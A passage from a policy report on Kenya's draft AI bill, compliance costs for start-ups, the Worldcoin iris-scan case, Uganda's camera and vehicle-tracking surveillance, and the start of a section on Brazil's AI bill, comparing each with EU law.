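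The bill has little more detail than this. The AI Act describes each practice it bans, whereas the Kenyan text names none. The Cabinet Secretary (a minister) would define the categories in regulations on the Commissioner's recommendation. Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a legal alert on small businesses, criticises this because companies could not tell from the statute whether their products were high-risk. The firm also objects that the tiers seem to depend on a system's sector rather than its function. A small financial company that automates its bookkeeping could end up in the same tier as a bank that automates its lending decisions.

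The text also contains drafting mistakes, some of them serious:

- The clause that sets the penalties refers to offences under section 34, but the offences are in section 35. Section 34 is a single sentence about public bodies.
- A budget clause gives a power to the "Data Commissioner", who runs a different office. The drafters probably carried the phrase over from Kenya's data protection law.
- One clause requires the "user" of a system to let people contest automated decisions. The bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, so a farmer refused a loan by software would, read literally, owe this safeguard as well as being entitled to it.

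A committee could correct all of these errors quickly, but the errors suggest that nobody had worked out how the clauses would apply to an actual product.

### A farm-advice app under two laws

Suppose a start-up in Nakuru makes an app for maize growers. A farmer photographs a diseased leaf, an image classifier suggests the cause, and a chatbot explains in Swahili what to spray. The start-up adapted both components from open-source models. It is the app's provider, and also its deployer because it runs the service.

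On a plain reading of the bill, the app would be high-risk because it works in agriculture. It would not be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because farming is not among the eight areas in Annex III and the app is not a safety component of a regulated product. The table compares the duties, and the EU column assumes that the start-up also offers the app in Europe.

| Duty | Kenya's bill | EU AI Act |
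|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks before launch, with human oversight | Yes | No |
| Assess the effect on human rights before launch | Yes | No |
| Make decisions traceable and explainable | Yes | No |
| Build in accuracy, robustness and security | Yes | No |
| Keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for five years | Yes | No |
| Assess the effect on jobs and offset it, for example by retraining workers | If the app is likely to affect employment | No |
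| Report to the regulator every year | Yes | No |
| Inform users | About the app's nature, purpose and limits, how far it is automated, and measures against bias | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| Mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated | No general duty for text | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Support AI literacy among staff | No | Yes |

Privacy law would apply in both places if the app handled personal data. The job assessment might well apply too, because county governments employ extension officers who give farmers much the same advice.

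The Kenyan column depends on regulations that do not exist. The bill requires the Commissioner to classify systems by risk, and a system counts as high-risk only if it poses "significant risks" to health, safety, rights or welfare. A lenient Commissioner could use that wording to place leaf diagnosis in a lower tier. The start-up would have to decide whether to build the app before knowing how it would be classified.

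Small changes to the product would change how EU law classifies it. If the start-up used its data on each farm to score farmers for seed loans, the scoring system would be high-risk under Annex III because it would assess people's creditworthiness. If the software controlled a spraying machine, it might count as a safety component. European legislators placed the heavier duties on these functions, not on ordinary farm advice.

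The bill adds agriculture to the European list in Annex III, and a country with millions of small farmers has good reason to care about AI in farming. A faithful copy of Annex III would have spared the Nakuru start-up the extra burden, so agriculture is a poor example of the harm done by copying European law.

Kenyan legislators could still protect farmers from bad advice. A family can lose most of a season's harvest after a wrong diagnosis, and the wrong dose of pesticide can poison someone. Legislators could require the start-up to test its classifier on photographs from Kenyan fields and publish the error rate for each disease. That would address the main danger more directly than a human rights assessment, and probably at lower cost.

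### What compliance might cost

Nobody has published a cost estimate for the Kenyan bill. The best available substitutes are European figures from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal's explanatory memorandum estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

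The supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gave a much higher cost estimate for companies without a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year.

The table applies these figures to an early-stage start-up that has raised €100,000, a sum chosen for illustration. For a company that has raised €1 million, each percentage would be a tenth as large.

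| Item | EU estimate (2021) | Share of €100,000 | Does the Kenyan bill require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000–7,000 | 6–7% | Broadly similar duties |
| Human oversight, per year | €5,000–8,000 | 5–8% | Yes |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | 3–7.5% | Not before launch, though the Office could audit |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | 193–330% | No |
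| Maintaining that system, per year | €71,400 | 71% | No |

The first two items add up to €11,000–15,000 in the first year, or 11–15% of everything the start-up has raised. If regulations also required outside verification, the total would be €14,000–22,500. A company could survive that, but it might have to give up a developer's salary for several months. It could not afford a full quality management system.

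These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers assumed European wages, and a Kenyan engineer or lawyer usually costs less. If local labour cost half as much, the first-year cost would fall to €5,500–7,500. But some of the work takes as long for a €20,000 app as for a €170,000 system, so compliance is proportionally more expensive for cheap products. The European estimates also leave out duties particular to the Kenyan bill, such as the job assessment. They are forecasts based on a draft law, and there is little experience to check them against because the EU's high-risk duties have not started yet.

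The cost of the record-keeping duty is easier to estimate. Suppose 50,000 farmers each send 20 photographs a year, at two megabytes a photograph. They would produce two terabytes a year, or ten after five years. At a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month, storing those ten terabytes would cost about $2,800 a year. Keeping the photographs secure is harder when there are a million new ones a year and many can be traced to a particular person's land.

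The most pessimistic estimate of the AI Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from large technology companies. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. That is roughly the top of the CEPS range for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year.

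Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the CEPS study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the large figure applies only to companies without a quality management system, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. The first point is little help to a new company in Nakuru, which will not have such a system. But the Kenyan bill does not require one, so Mueller's €400,000 is a bad guide to the bill's cost.

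The second point holds for Europe but much less for Kenya. Ngugi describes a Kenyan AI sector made up of start-ups that adapt open-source tools for agriculture, healthcare, lending and education. All four fall within the bill's high-risk sectors. The high-risk tier, which was designed as an exception in Europe, could therefore cover most of what Kenyan developers make.

### Duties for every small business

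Some of the bill's duties would apply to many businesses outside the AI industry. Every provider and deployer, whatever its system's risk level, would have to tell users how automated the system is and what it has done to find and reduce bias. Bowmans, a law firm, says one obligation that applies at every risk level is arguably disproportionate for low-risk systems. Oraro & Company Advocates has the same concern about Kenya's 7.4 million micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, many of which already use chatbots or mobile accounting software.

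A hardware shop owner who answers customers through an automated WhatsApp assistant, for example, did not train the underlying model and cannot test it for bias. The owner would have to get the information from the company that made the model, which may be in California. Failure to disclose it would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to KES 1 million (about $7,700 at 130 shillings to the dollar), up to six months in prison, or both.

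The same shop might also have to deal with several regulators. Oraro & Company Advocates list the data protection, communications and competition authorities and the central bank as bodies whose work could overlap with the Commissioner's. The Commissioner could delegate powers to an existing regulator, but Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, finds no procedure for sharing cases or settling disputes between them. A start-up that added seed loans to its farm app might have to explain the same scoring model to the Commissioner, the central bank and the data protection office.

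### Fines and prison

The maximum penalty is a fine of KES 5 million (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both. It applies to deploying a banned system, launching a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, skipping a job assessment, or distributing synthetic images of a person without consent where harm is likely. Lawyers at Oraro & Company Advocates call these penalties "reasonable and proportionate" in their clause-by-clause commentary, but warn of disproportionate risk to small businesses in their June alert.

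The EU AI Act caps fines for breaches of its high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and Orembo points out that small companies face whichever amount is lower. A start-up with a turnover of KES 10 million could therefore be fined at most KES 300,000 under the European formula. The Kenyan ceiling is KES 5 million, which is almost 17 times as high and equals half the company's annual turnover. Kenya's ceiling is higher than the EU's for small companies with a turnover below about KES 167 million, or $1.3 million.

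Above that point the Kenyan fine is lighter, and for a multinational it would be negligible. A fixed ceiling is hardest on the smallest firms. The Commissioner's administrative fines might correct this, but the bill leaves their size to be set by regulations.

The bigger difference is that the Kenyan bill allows prison sentences, while the AI Act itself sets only administrative fines for companies. Under the bill, a director who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. In a start-up with two founders, both will usually know what the company has launched. The company itself has no due diligence defence, however careful it was, and Oraro & Company Advocates recommend adding one for businesses that make a genuine effort to comply.

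Under the bill, the Commissioner would publish ethical guidelines on matters such as fairness and energy use, and anyone who broke them would commit a crime if the breach led to bias, discrimination or harm. Guidelines are usually not legally binding, but the Commissioner could in effect widen the criminal law by revising these, without a vote in Parliament.

Kenyan developers have reason to take criminal clauses seriously. Orembo recounts the May 2025 arrest of Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built a tool for emailing objections to a parliamentary committee. Prosecutors also charged a student, David Mokaya, over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, but a court acquitted him in early 2026. Both cases arose under existing law. The bill's synthetic media offence requires no intent to deceive and has no exemption for satire, although the minister could add exceptions by regulation.

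### What the drafters left out

Orembo mainly criticizes the drafters for borrowing the AI Act's risk tiers without its graded penalties. The EU's heaviest fines are for banned practices, but under Kenya's bill a government department running a banned surveillance system could receive the same sentence as a person who shared a harmful fake picture.

Kenya's bill also omits the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models, including the duty to inform firms that build on them, which could have helped local developers. Latif calls the lack of any rules on such models the bill's most important structural gap. If a hospital in Nairobi uses a diagnostic tool built on an American model and the tool makes a mistake, the Kenyan company that deployed it is accountable to the Commissioner, but the company that chose the model's training data is not.

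Latif may overstate how completely foreign companies escape the bill. It defines a provider as anyone, with or without a Kenyan address, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. A foreign company that offers its own chatbot to Kenyans seems to fit that definition, though one that only supplies a model to a Kenyan start-up may not. In either case, the Commissioner's main powers, such as inspecting premises, are of little use against a company with no office in Kenya.

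A duty to pass information down the supply chain would add fairly little work for model makers, since those that serve the EU already prepare the documents. The shop owner with the WhatsApp assistant could then copy a paragraph from the supplier instead of guessing. Kenya could have trouble enforcing the duty abroad, but the bill could excuse a small business whose supplier refused to provide the information.

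The bill's critics want it to follow European law more closely in several places. Orembo wants an exemption for satire and cites the AI Act's lighter labelling rules for artistic work. Oraro & Company Advocates recommend a proportionate approach "similar to that reflected in the EU AI Act". These critics accept borrowing from European law, but object that Kenya would get the European categories without the concessions that European companies won during years of lobbying and negotiation.

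### The case for having a law

Supporters can point to people whom Kenyan law protects poorly today. Mobile lenders use software to decide within seconds who may borrow and at what price, based on transactions, social contacts and phone data. Latif notes that the central bank's 2022 rules for digital lenders acknowledge this kind of lending but do not regulate how the algorithms decide. The technology lawyer Mike Olukoye told TechCabal that tighter controls are needed because AI now influences credit, hiring and access to services. Data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but it was not written for machine learning.

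The bill is long but would give these borrowers limited protection. Latif gives the example of a person refused a loan because of a postal address that correlates with income and race. The applicant could seek an explanation and a human review, but the bill creates no right to compensation. These protections would depend on a Commissioner whose budget Latif considers far too small. Latif contrasts the lack of a right to compensation with the EU's plans for an AI liability directive, but the European Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025 and now relies on revised product liability rules.

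Sandboxes are the bill's main concession to innovators. The Commissioner would have to set them up and give priority to products that serve national needs, which could well include a crop-disease app. But the text contains no exemption from the high-risk duties for participants, and it makes breaking a sandbox's conditions a new offence, punishable by a fine of up to KES 5 million or two years in prison. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. A cautious founder in Nakuru might therefore be safer staying out of the Kenyan sandbox.

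Another reply to the burden argument is that Kenyan companies with customers in the EU must meet European standards anyway, so a similar law at home adds little work. This is a good argument for a company that sells recruitment software in both Nairobi and Berlin, because the company could reuse in Kenya much of the compliance work it must do for its German customers. It would save the most work if Kenya accepted the same documents, but the bill does not promise that.

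The argument fails for the farm app. Its users are Kenyan maize growers, and even if it found customers in Spain, the AI Act would not class it as high-risk. The argument also fails for a start-up that lends only to Kenyans. The start-up would have no European compliance work to reuse, and European law would not protect its borrowers.

A narrower bill could answer much of the committee's first objection. It could replace the list of sectors with a list of decisions, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or denying a public service. That would cover the harms Olukoye describes while leaving out leaf diagnosis and bookkeeping. Fines could rise with turnover, and prison could be reserved for deliberate abuse. Most of these features already exist in the AI Act. Parliament doesn't need a general policy on AI before adopting them, and waiting for one would leave mobile lenders scoring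 borrowers under the 2022 rules.

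## Privacy law and state surveillance in Kenya and Uganda

Nobody has yet had to apply Kenya's AI bill, but Kenyan officials and judges have worked for several years with another European-style law, the Data Protection Act of 2019, which draws heavily on the GDPR. Uganda passed a Data Protection and Privacy Act the same year. In Kenya, the law helped force a foreign company to delete iris scans it had taken from the public. Uganda's law has done almost nothing to control who may see the data from tracking devices that the government is fitting to the country's vehicles.

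### The case for importing safeguards

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data needs a lawful reason, such as the person's consent. It must say why it wants the data, collect no more than it needs, and protect the data even after sending it abroad. Before a risky project, it must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out how the project could harm people and how the organisation will address those risks. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law, can investigate the organisation and order it to stop.

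Data privacy laws have spread much further than AI laws. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with privacy laws in early 2023, and Okolo and Raji credit the Brussels effect with making the GDPR the accepted model.

The case for borrowing foreign rules is stronger for privacy than for AI in farming. A country's crops and lenders may differ from Europe's, but people everywhere have an interest in controlling the use of their faces, fingerprints and irises, which they can't replace as they would a stolen password. Companies may also prefer to collect data where the rules are weak. Nora Mbagathi, who runs the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates over constitutional rights, complained that the world treats Africa as "an extractable data source". Local judges applying a borrowed law can also consult years of foreign court decisions.

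Borrowing foreign rules has a further advantage when the state conducts the surveillance. A government that monitors its citizens has an interest in weak rules, which undermines the case for local rules because that case relies on the government to weigh local priorities fairly. Ministers who draft a surveillance law from scratch can leave out whatever would hinder the police without drawing attention to it. If they start from a well-known foreign model, judges, journalists and opposition MPs can at least see what they removed.

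### How Kenya stopped Worldcoin

Worldcoin scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives each person a digital ID meant to prove that the holder is a real and unique human. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded the project, which pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. In mid-2023, thousands of Kenyans crowded into a Nairobi conference centre for tokens worth about KES 7,000, or $50. The government halted the scanning within days, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

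In March 2022 the office of Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner discovered that Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, was collecting sensitive data without having registered, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In June the office told the company to restrict its processing until 60 days had passed or it had shown a lawful basis. The company's lawyers replied in September that their clients would carry on. The judge called this "utter defiance", although the 60 days had run out by then.

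The Commissioner later registered two of the project's companies anyway, and did not cancel their certificates until September 2023, a month after the government stopped the scanning. Enforcement before that summer had consisted mainly of sending letters.

The Katiba Institute and four other organisations went to court in August 2023. On 6 September the Commissioner found Tools for Humanity liable for breaching the right to privacy, according to CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Commissioner had also asked a court to secure the data during the investigation, but the companies opposed the request, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2024). In June 2024 Tools for Humanity announced that it would resume work in Kenya because prosecutors had closed their case, though the civil suit was still pending.

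Justice Roselyne Aburili decided it on 5 May 2025. The judge found that the Worldcoin companies and their Kenyan agent had broken the law in several ways:

- They began collecting iris and face scans before registering.
- They had no valid impact assessment. The companies replied that they had submitted and updated one, but the judge accepted the Commissioner's view that it fell short.
- People's consent was not free, specific or informed. The tokens put pressure on poor people to agree, and agents sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms on a user's behalf.
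- They sent the data abroad without showing that they had met the conditions for doing so.
- They used the Orb without the technical approval that Kenya requires for communications equipment.

The judge quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect the data and gave the companies seven days to delete it under the Commissioner's supervision. The companies may not scan anyone in Kenya again without an adequate assessment, and they may not use cryptocurrency to obtain consent. Any company that had never registered must do so before scanning again. The court imposed no fine and awarded no compensation, and each side paid its own costs.

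The companies deleted the data, as the court's main order required. Katiba Institute and the Commissioner, whom RegTech Africa cites, have both confirmed the deletion, though it is unclear whether the companies met the seven-day deadline. Worldcoin can still return if it meets the court's conditions, which would mean persuading people to have their eyes scanned without paying them in tokens.

Kenya acted against Worldcoin sooner than Europe did. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in Spain in March 2024, seven months after the Kenyan halt.

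Only part of this was due to the borrowed law. The rules on consent, impact assessments and transfers abroad have close equivalents in the GDPR, and the judge cited decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. But the GDPR has no general duty to register, and the approval rule for the Orb comes from Kenyan telecommunications law. Breaches of the registration and approval rules were also the easiest to prove, because they depend only on whether a company has a certificate.

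The suit depended on Kenya's 2010 constitution. The Data Protection Act allows only "data subjects", the people whose data an organisation holds, to complain to the Commissioner. Worldcoin's lawyers argued that the five organisations therefore had no right to sue. The judge disagreed, because the constitution lets anyone go to court over a breach of the Bill of Rights. Without that provision, someone who had queued for $50 would have had to sue several foreign companies.

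### What Uganda's cameras and trackers do

Uganda has built two linked surveillance systems in response to a series of killings by gunmen on motorcycles. The killings led President Yoweri Museveni to announce a nine-point security plan in 2018.

The older system is a network of police cameras with facial recognition, which the government bought from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Some cameras read number plates. The software turns the image of a plate into text, checks it against lists of vehicles, such as stolen or wanted ones, and stores the time and place. Officers watch the pictures from a command centre at police headquarters in Naguru, Kampala, according to The Independent's *How Uganda’s Digital Number Plates Became Spy Tools* (2025).

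Uganda's newer surveillance system, the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System, tracks vehicles even where there are no cameras. According to court papers published by the law library ULII, the government made its agreement with a Russian firm, Joint Stock Company Global Security, in July 2021. The rollout began in November 2023. Ugandans call the scheme "digital number plates", but a separate device inside the vehicle does the tracking. Its SIM card connects it to a mobile network, which lets police see the vehicle's location in real time. Foreign vehicles must also carry a device while they are in the country.

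| | Police cameras | Vehicle trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Huawei, from China | Joint Stock Company Global Security, from Russia |
| Cost | $126 million | $257 million planned, $115 million invested by July 2026 |
| What police can see | Faces, number plates, street scenes | A vehicle's location |
| Use against alleged protesters | Police confirmed it in 2020 | No confirmed case |

The cameras have helped solve serious crimes. In June 2021, gunmen fired 56 bullets at the car of Katumba Wamala, then works minister, killing his daughter. Katumba told MPs that police footage had helped identify the suspects now on trial (Kimathi, 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). He did not know whether the Russian system had added anything. It could not have helped in that case, because the attack came a month before the government signed the agreement.

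Evidence on the trackers is mixed. Police told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that they had recovered 337 of 375 stolen vehicles (90%). MPs who visited the command centre confirmed that vehicles can be tracked, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Verifies Digital Number Plate Tracking Works* (2026). For motorcycles, which the killers had used, police reported 174 recoveries from 782 thefts (22%). The Observer's *Digital plates* (2026), a newspaper editorial, pointed out that nobody had shown how many of these recoveries came from trackers rather than cameras or ordinary police work.

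The inquiry also heard about serious faults in the system, according to allAfrica's *Museveni Orders Itms Contractor to Explain Cost Increase, Tracking Gaps* (2026). The system could trace a stolen vehicle only within four days of the theft report. The contractor had installed none of the 350 cameras it had promised and was relying on the police network. Of the 5,110 plates made for government vehicles, 1,499 had stopped working.

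Kahinda Otafiire, the former internal affairs minister, told the inquiry about an experiment in which someone removed a car's plates and took them to the minister's office, while the system still showed the car where it was parked. A release from the Parliament of Uganda (2026) presented this as a weakness, but for anyone worried about surveillance it is closer to a sign of the system's strength, because the tracker could still locate the car without its plates.

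Motorists pay for the scheme. A new registration costs UGX 714,300 (about $190), up from UGX 137,000. Mwine Mpaka, who chairs the inquiry, estimates that the company could collect UGX 3.3 trillion over the ten-year contract. That is about $870 million at the current exchange rate, more than three times the planned investment. The contractor's feasibility estimate was $123 million, compared with $257 million in the government's financial model, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Questions Legality of Digital Number Plate Deal* (2026).

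The contract also entitled the private company, which helps run a police system, to 80% of the revenue, so the company profits when drivers break the law. That share was based on a forecast that each motorist would commit at least four traffic offences a year.

### Use against the opposition

The clearest case of political surveillance in Uganda came before the trackers existed. In November 2020, two months before an election, protests broke out after two opposition presidential candidates were arrested. Police arrested more than 836 people and confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the suspects, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Human Rights Watch says police also acknowledged using facial recognition and number-plate recognition. It documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters during the same period.

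A 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation alleged that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into the encrypted messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine (recounted in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical*, 2019). Huawei denied it. Even if the report is right, it concerns phone hacking, not the street cameras.

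Nobody has publicly proved that officials have used the vehicle trackers against opponents. Joel Ssenyonyi, leader of the opposition in Parliament, told The Independent that the plates were "not about beefing up security but political surveillance", and that cameras surrounded Bobi Wine's home. Sanyu FM's *New Number Plate Company Refutes Reports of Data Privacy Violation* reports that the contractor's managing director, Damir Makhmutov, responded to such claims by saying the project was for public safety and police investigations, not for tracking private citizens.

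The lack of proof is not very reassuring, because Ugandans cannot find out. In *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there’s no law that says who can look* (2026), Uri Ludger of the digital rights group Thraets pointed out that the government has published no rules on who may search the location data, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the system logs the searches. Ludger also reported that the transport ministry is linking vehicle records to owners' phone numbers and email addresses. A year of such records could show who attended an opposition meeting, whom they drove home and how to reach them. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Military Seizing Government Critics* (2026) accused Uganda's army of seizing government critics and holding them incommunicado.

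### What Uganda's privacy law leaves open

Uganda's privacy act applies to public bodies as well as companies, so it should clearly have applied to the trackers. CIPESA, a Kampala-based technology policy group, told the inquiry that there was no published impact assessment. In Wanyama (2026), *CIPESA Submits Comments to Parliament on Uganda’s Digital Number Plate Project*, the group also warned that official descriptions of the technology contradict each other. These contradictions make it hard for motorists to know what they would be consenting to. Ludger found no sign in the hearings that the government had consulted the Personal Data Protection Office, which enforces the act, before the system went live.

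Uganda's data protection office is part of the government's own information technology authority. A report by CIPESA and two other groups found that the office lacks sufficient power to fine offenders or compensate victims (described in Kisakye, 2026, *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights*). Even the Electoral Commission, which holds data on every voter, reportedly did not register with the office until after the January 2026 election.

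The act has even wider exemptions, allowing organisations to collect personal data without consent when necessary for national security, the work of a public body, or preventing and investigating crime. These exemptions cover almost any police camera. Two older laws, the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2002 and an interception act of 2010, give the state further powers to monitor communications. Human Rights Watch argues that these provisions are too broad to satisfy international law, which allows intrusions on privacy only when they are necessary and proportionate.

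Officials have also cited security to limit scrutiny. In 2023 the deputy speaker sent an inquiry into the tracking deal to a classified committee whose report the public would not see. The 2026 inquiry has been far more open, and critics from inside the government have testified. Sam Mayanja, the attorney general, told MPs that the contract was null and void, according to *Minister: Digital plates deal is unlawful* (Serugo, 2026).

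Museveni then met the committee. An official in the president's office said afterwards that Museveni had warned MPs against inaccurate reports on what was primarily a security project (allAfrica, *Museveni Warns MPs Against Inaccurate Reports*, 2026). The committee was still preparing its findings in early November.

MPs have focused mostly on the contract, the price and whether the trackers work. These questions are important, but a cheaper and more reliable tracker would not improve privacy. CIPESA asked for changes that would protect privacy, including legal limits on how officials use the data, oversight by judges and more powers for the data protection office.

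### Foreign firms and governments compared

Imported privacy law may restrain foreign companies but leave governments unrestrained, which would explain the contrast between the Worldcoin and vehicle-tracker cases. The contrast could also arise because the cases come from different countries, with different courts and politics. One more case from each country helps to separate these explanations.

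| | Foreign company | Own government |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Worldcoin: the High Court ordered deletion in 2025, and the regulator confirmed it | Huduma identity card: the High Court found in 2021 that the state had skipped the impact assessment |
| Uganda | Google: the data protection office ruled in 2025 that it had failed to register | Vehicle trackers: no published assessment and no known action by the office |

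The Katiba Institute also brought the Huduma case, and the applicants against Worldcoin relied on the ruling. The ruling shows that the same duty can bind a government if a court is willing to enforce it. But its effect was limited, because the state could continue after doing the assessment, and a later government dropped the card and launched another digital identity scheme, Maisha Namba, in 2023.

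In July 2025, after four Ugandans complained about Google, Uganda's data protection office gave the company 30 days to register. Registering is easy for Google, but the office did apply the law to one of the world's largest companies. It is not known to have taken similar action over the trackers.

In both countries, privacy law restrained the foreign company more than the state, probably for reasons that have little to do with how the law is written. A company needs permits, local agents and paying users, and it cannot invoke national security. Regulators who act against a company usually have their government's support, as Kenya's Commissioner did once ministers had halted the scanning, but officials who challenge the police risk losing their budget or their job.

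The courts made the larger difference. A Kenyan organisation could sue on behalf of the public, the judges were willing to rule against the state, and the state took some notice of their rulings. Copying the GDPR does not give a country these conditions.

The GDPR excludes police work against crime, which the EU regulates through a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. National security lies outside EU law, so national courts and the European Court of Human Rights control it. Countries that copied only the GDPR therefore took the part of the European system designed mainly for companies and ordinary public services.

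### Would Europe's limits on facial recognition have helped?

The AI Act does address police cameras. Its ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has three exceptions:

- searching for specific missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

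Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing such use, and police must normally get approval from a judge or an independent authority beforehand. In an emergency they can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours.

These rules would have distinguished fairly well between the two best-known uses of Uganda's cameras. Police could have searched for Katumba's attackers, because murder is on the list, but they could not have scanned crowds for people who had merely joined the 2020 protests, because rioting and unlawful assembly are not on it.

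Ugandan police probably worked from recordings, because much of their search for protesters took place after the protests. The EU AI Act treats facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it. Police may not use it in an untargeted way, and they must ask for approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties until December 2027. If Uganda had copied the Act's ban on live recognition, the method police most likely used would still have been legal. Copying the rules on recorded footage would have required police to justify their searches.

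Neither rule, if copied, would have covered the vehicle trackers. Both concern biometric identification, which means recognising people by their bodies or behaviour. Number plates and SIM cards under dashboards are not biometric. The trackers could reveal as much about an opposition organiser as a camera could, and far more cheaply, because each device identifies its vehicle without recognition software.

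The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. In Europe, police could hardly claim this exemption for a system that also issues speeding fines. In Uganda, the president already describes the trackers as primarily a security project, and the government could drop the word "exclusively" from its own version of the exemption. Requiring a judge's approval would also offer little protection if judges rarely refused the police.

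Governments can ignore court rulings against surveillance, as a Russian case shows. In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition to track down Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the court's system and had no intention of complying.

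The Brussels effect would not have led Uganda's suppliers to follow EU rules there either. Global Security built its system to order for Uganda, and Huawei can sell a camera network in Kampala with functions that a European city would have to switch off.

The ban would have been worth having in 2020, mainly because defence lawyers could have cited it, but it would probably not have stopped the arrests. For Uganda today, a short domestic law on location data would do more. It could name the agencies allowed to search the records, require a judge's approval for each search, and require independent checks of the logs. Ludger proposes rules of this kind, and Uganda could adopt them without waiting for a general AI law.

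### What copied privacy laws achieve and cost

Enforcement is the most common weakness. In a 2026 analysis of African AI policy carried by allAfrica, technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write that many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up an authority to enforce them, or have given the authority too few resources. They suggest that legislators' neglect of local conditions may explain why the standards work poorly. Okolo and Raji cite several other studies that raise similar concerns about enforcement capacity and about how well European rules suit other societies.

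The evidence from Kenya and Uganda supports only part of this criticism. Uganda's act looks like the kind of law Yilma and Mutung'u describe. Kenya's Commissioner was slow to act on Worldcoin, but in September 2023 the office fined a digital lender almost KES 3 million for sending threatening messages to people whose details it had taken from borrowers' phones. The two laws were passed in the same year and drew on much the same European sources, so foreign origin alone cannot explain why their records are so different.

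Laws copied from the GDPR are often weaker than the original in ways that supporters overlook. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's maximum is KES 5 million (about $38,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. A fine of that size would hardly have affected Worldcoin, which had been offering each participant $50. The order to stop collecting data and delete what it had collected mattered more, and even a poor country can provide for such orders in its law.

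Economists have measured the cost of privacy law to businesses mainly for the GDPR itself. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries. Those exposed to the regulation through sales to Europeans saw profits fall by 8% and sales by 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones were relatively unaffected. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the regulation drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones.

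These results should worry a government that wants local start-ups, but they do not transfer directly to Kenya. App developers in Europe were reacting to fines of up to €20 million and to regulators who might impose them. Kenyan law sets a much lower maximum fine, exempts many of the smallest businesses from registration, and charges other small firms KES 4,000 (about $31) to register. Some of the losses in Europe may also have been harmless or even useful, if the apps that disappeared had few users or depended on collecting data they did not need. There seem to be no comparable estimates for African privacy laws. Weak enforcement would also limit such losses, so a low estimate would not necessarily mean that a law was well designed.

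Privacy law may also help trade. The European Commission can recognise another country's privacy law as adequate, which lets companies send personal data there without extra legal safeguards. Kenya opened talks with the Commission about this in 2024. Recognition would help Nairobi firms that handle customer calls or medical records for European clients. The Commission also examines how much access the country's security agencies have to the data, so a government that wants the trade has a reason to limit its surveillance.

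## Brazil's rewriting of the European model

Brazil's legislators have spent more than three years turning European AI rules into a Brazilian law. Like the EU's AI Act, Bill 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by risk, but it goes beyond European law in some places, notably by requiring AI developers to pay for the copyrighted work they train on. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not voted on it. In the meantime, the bodies that run Brazil's courts and elections have adopted binding AI rules of their own.

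### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

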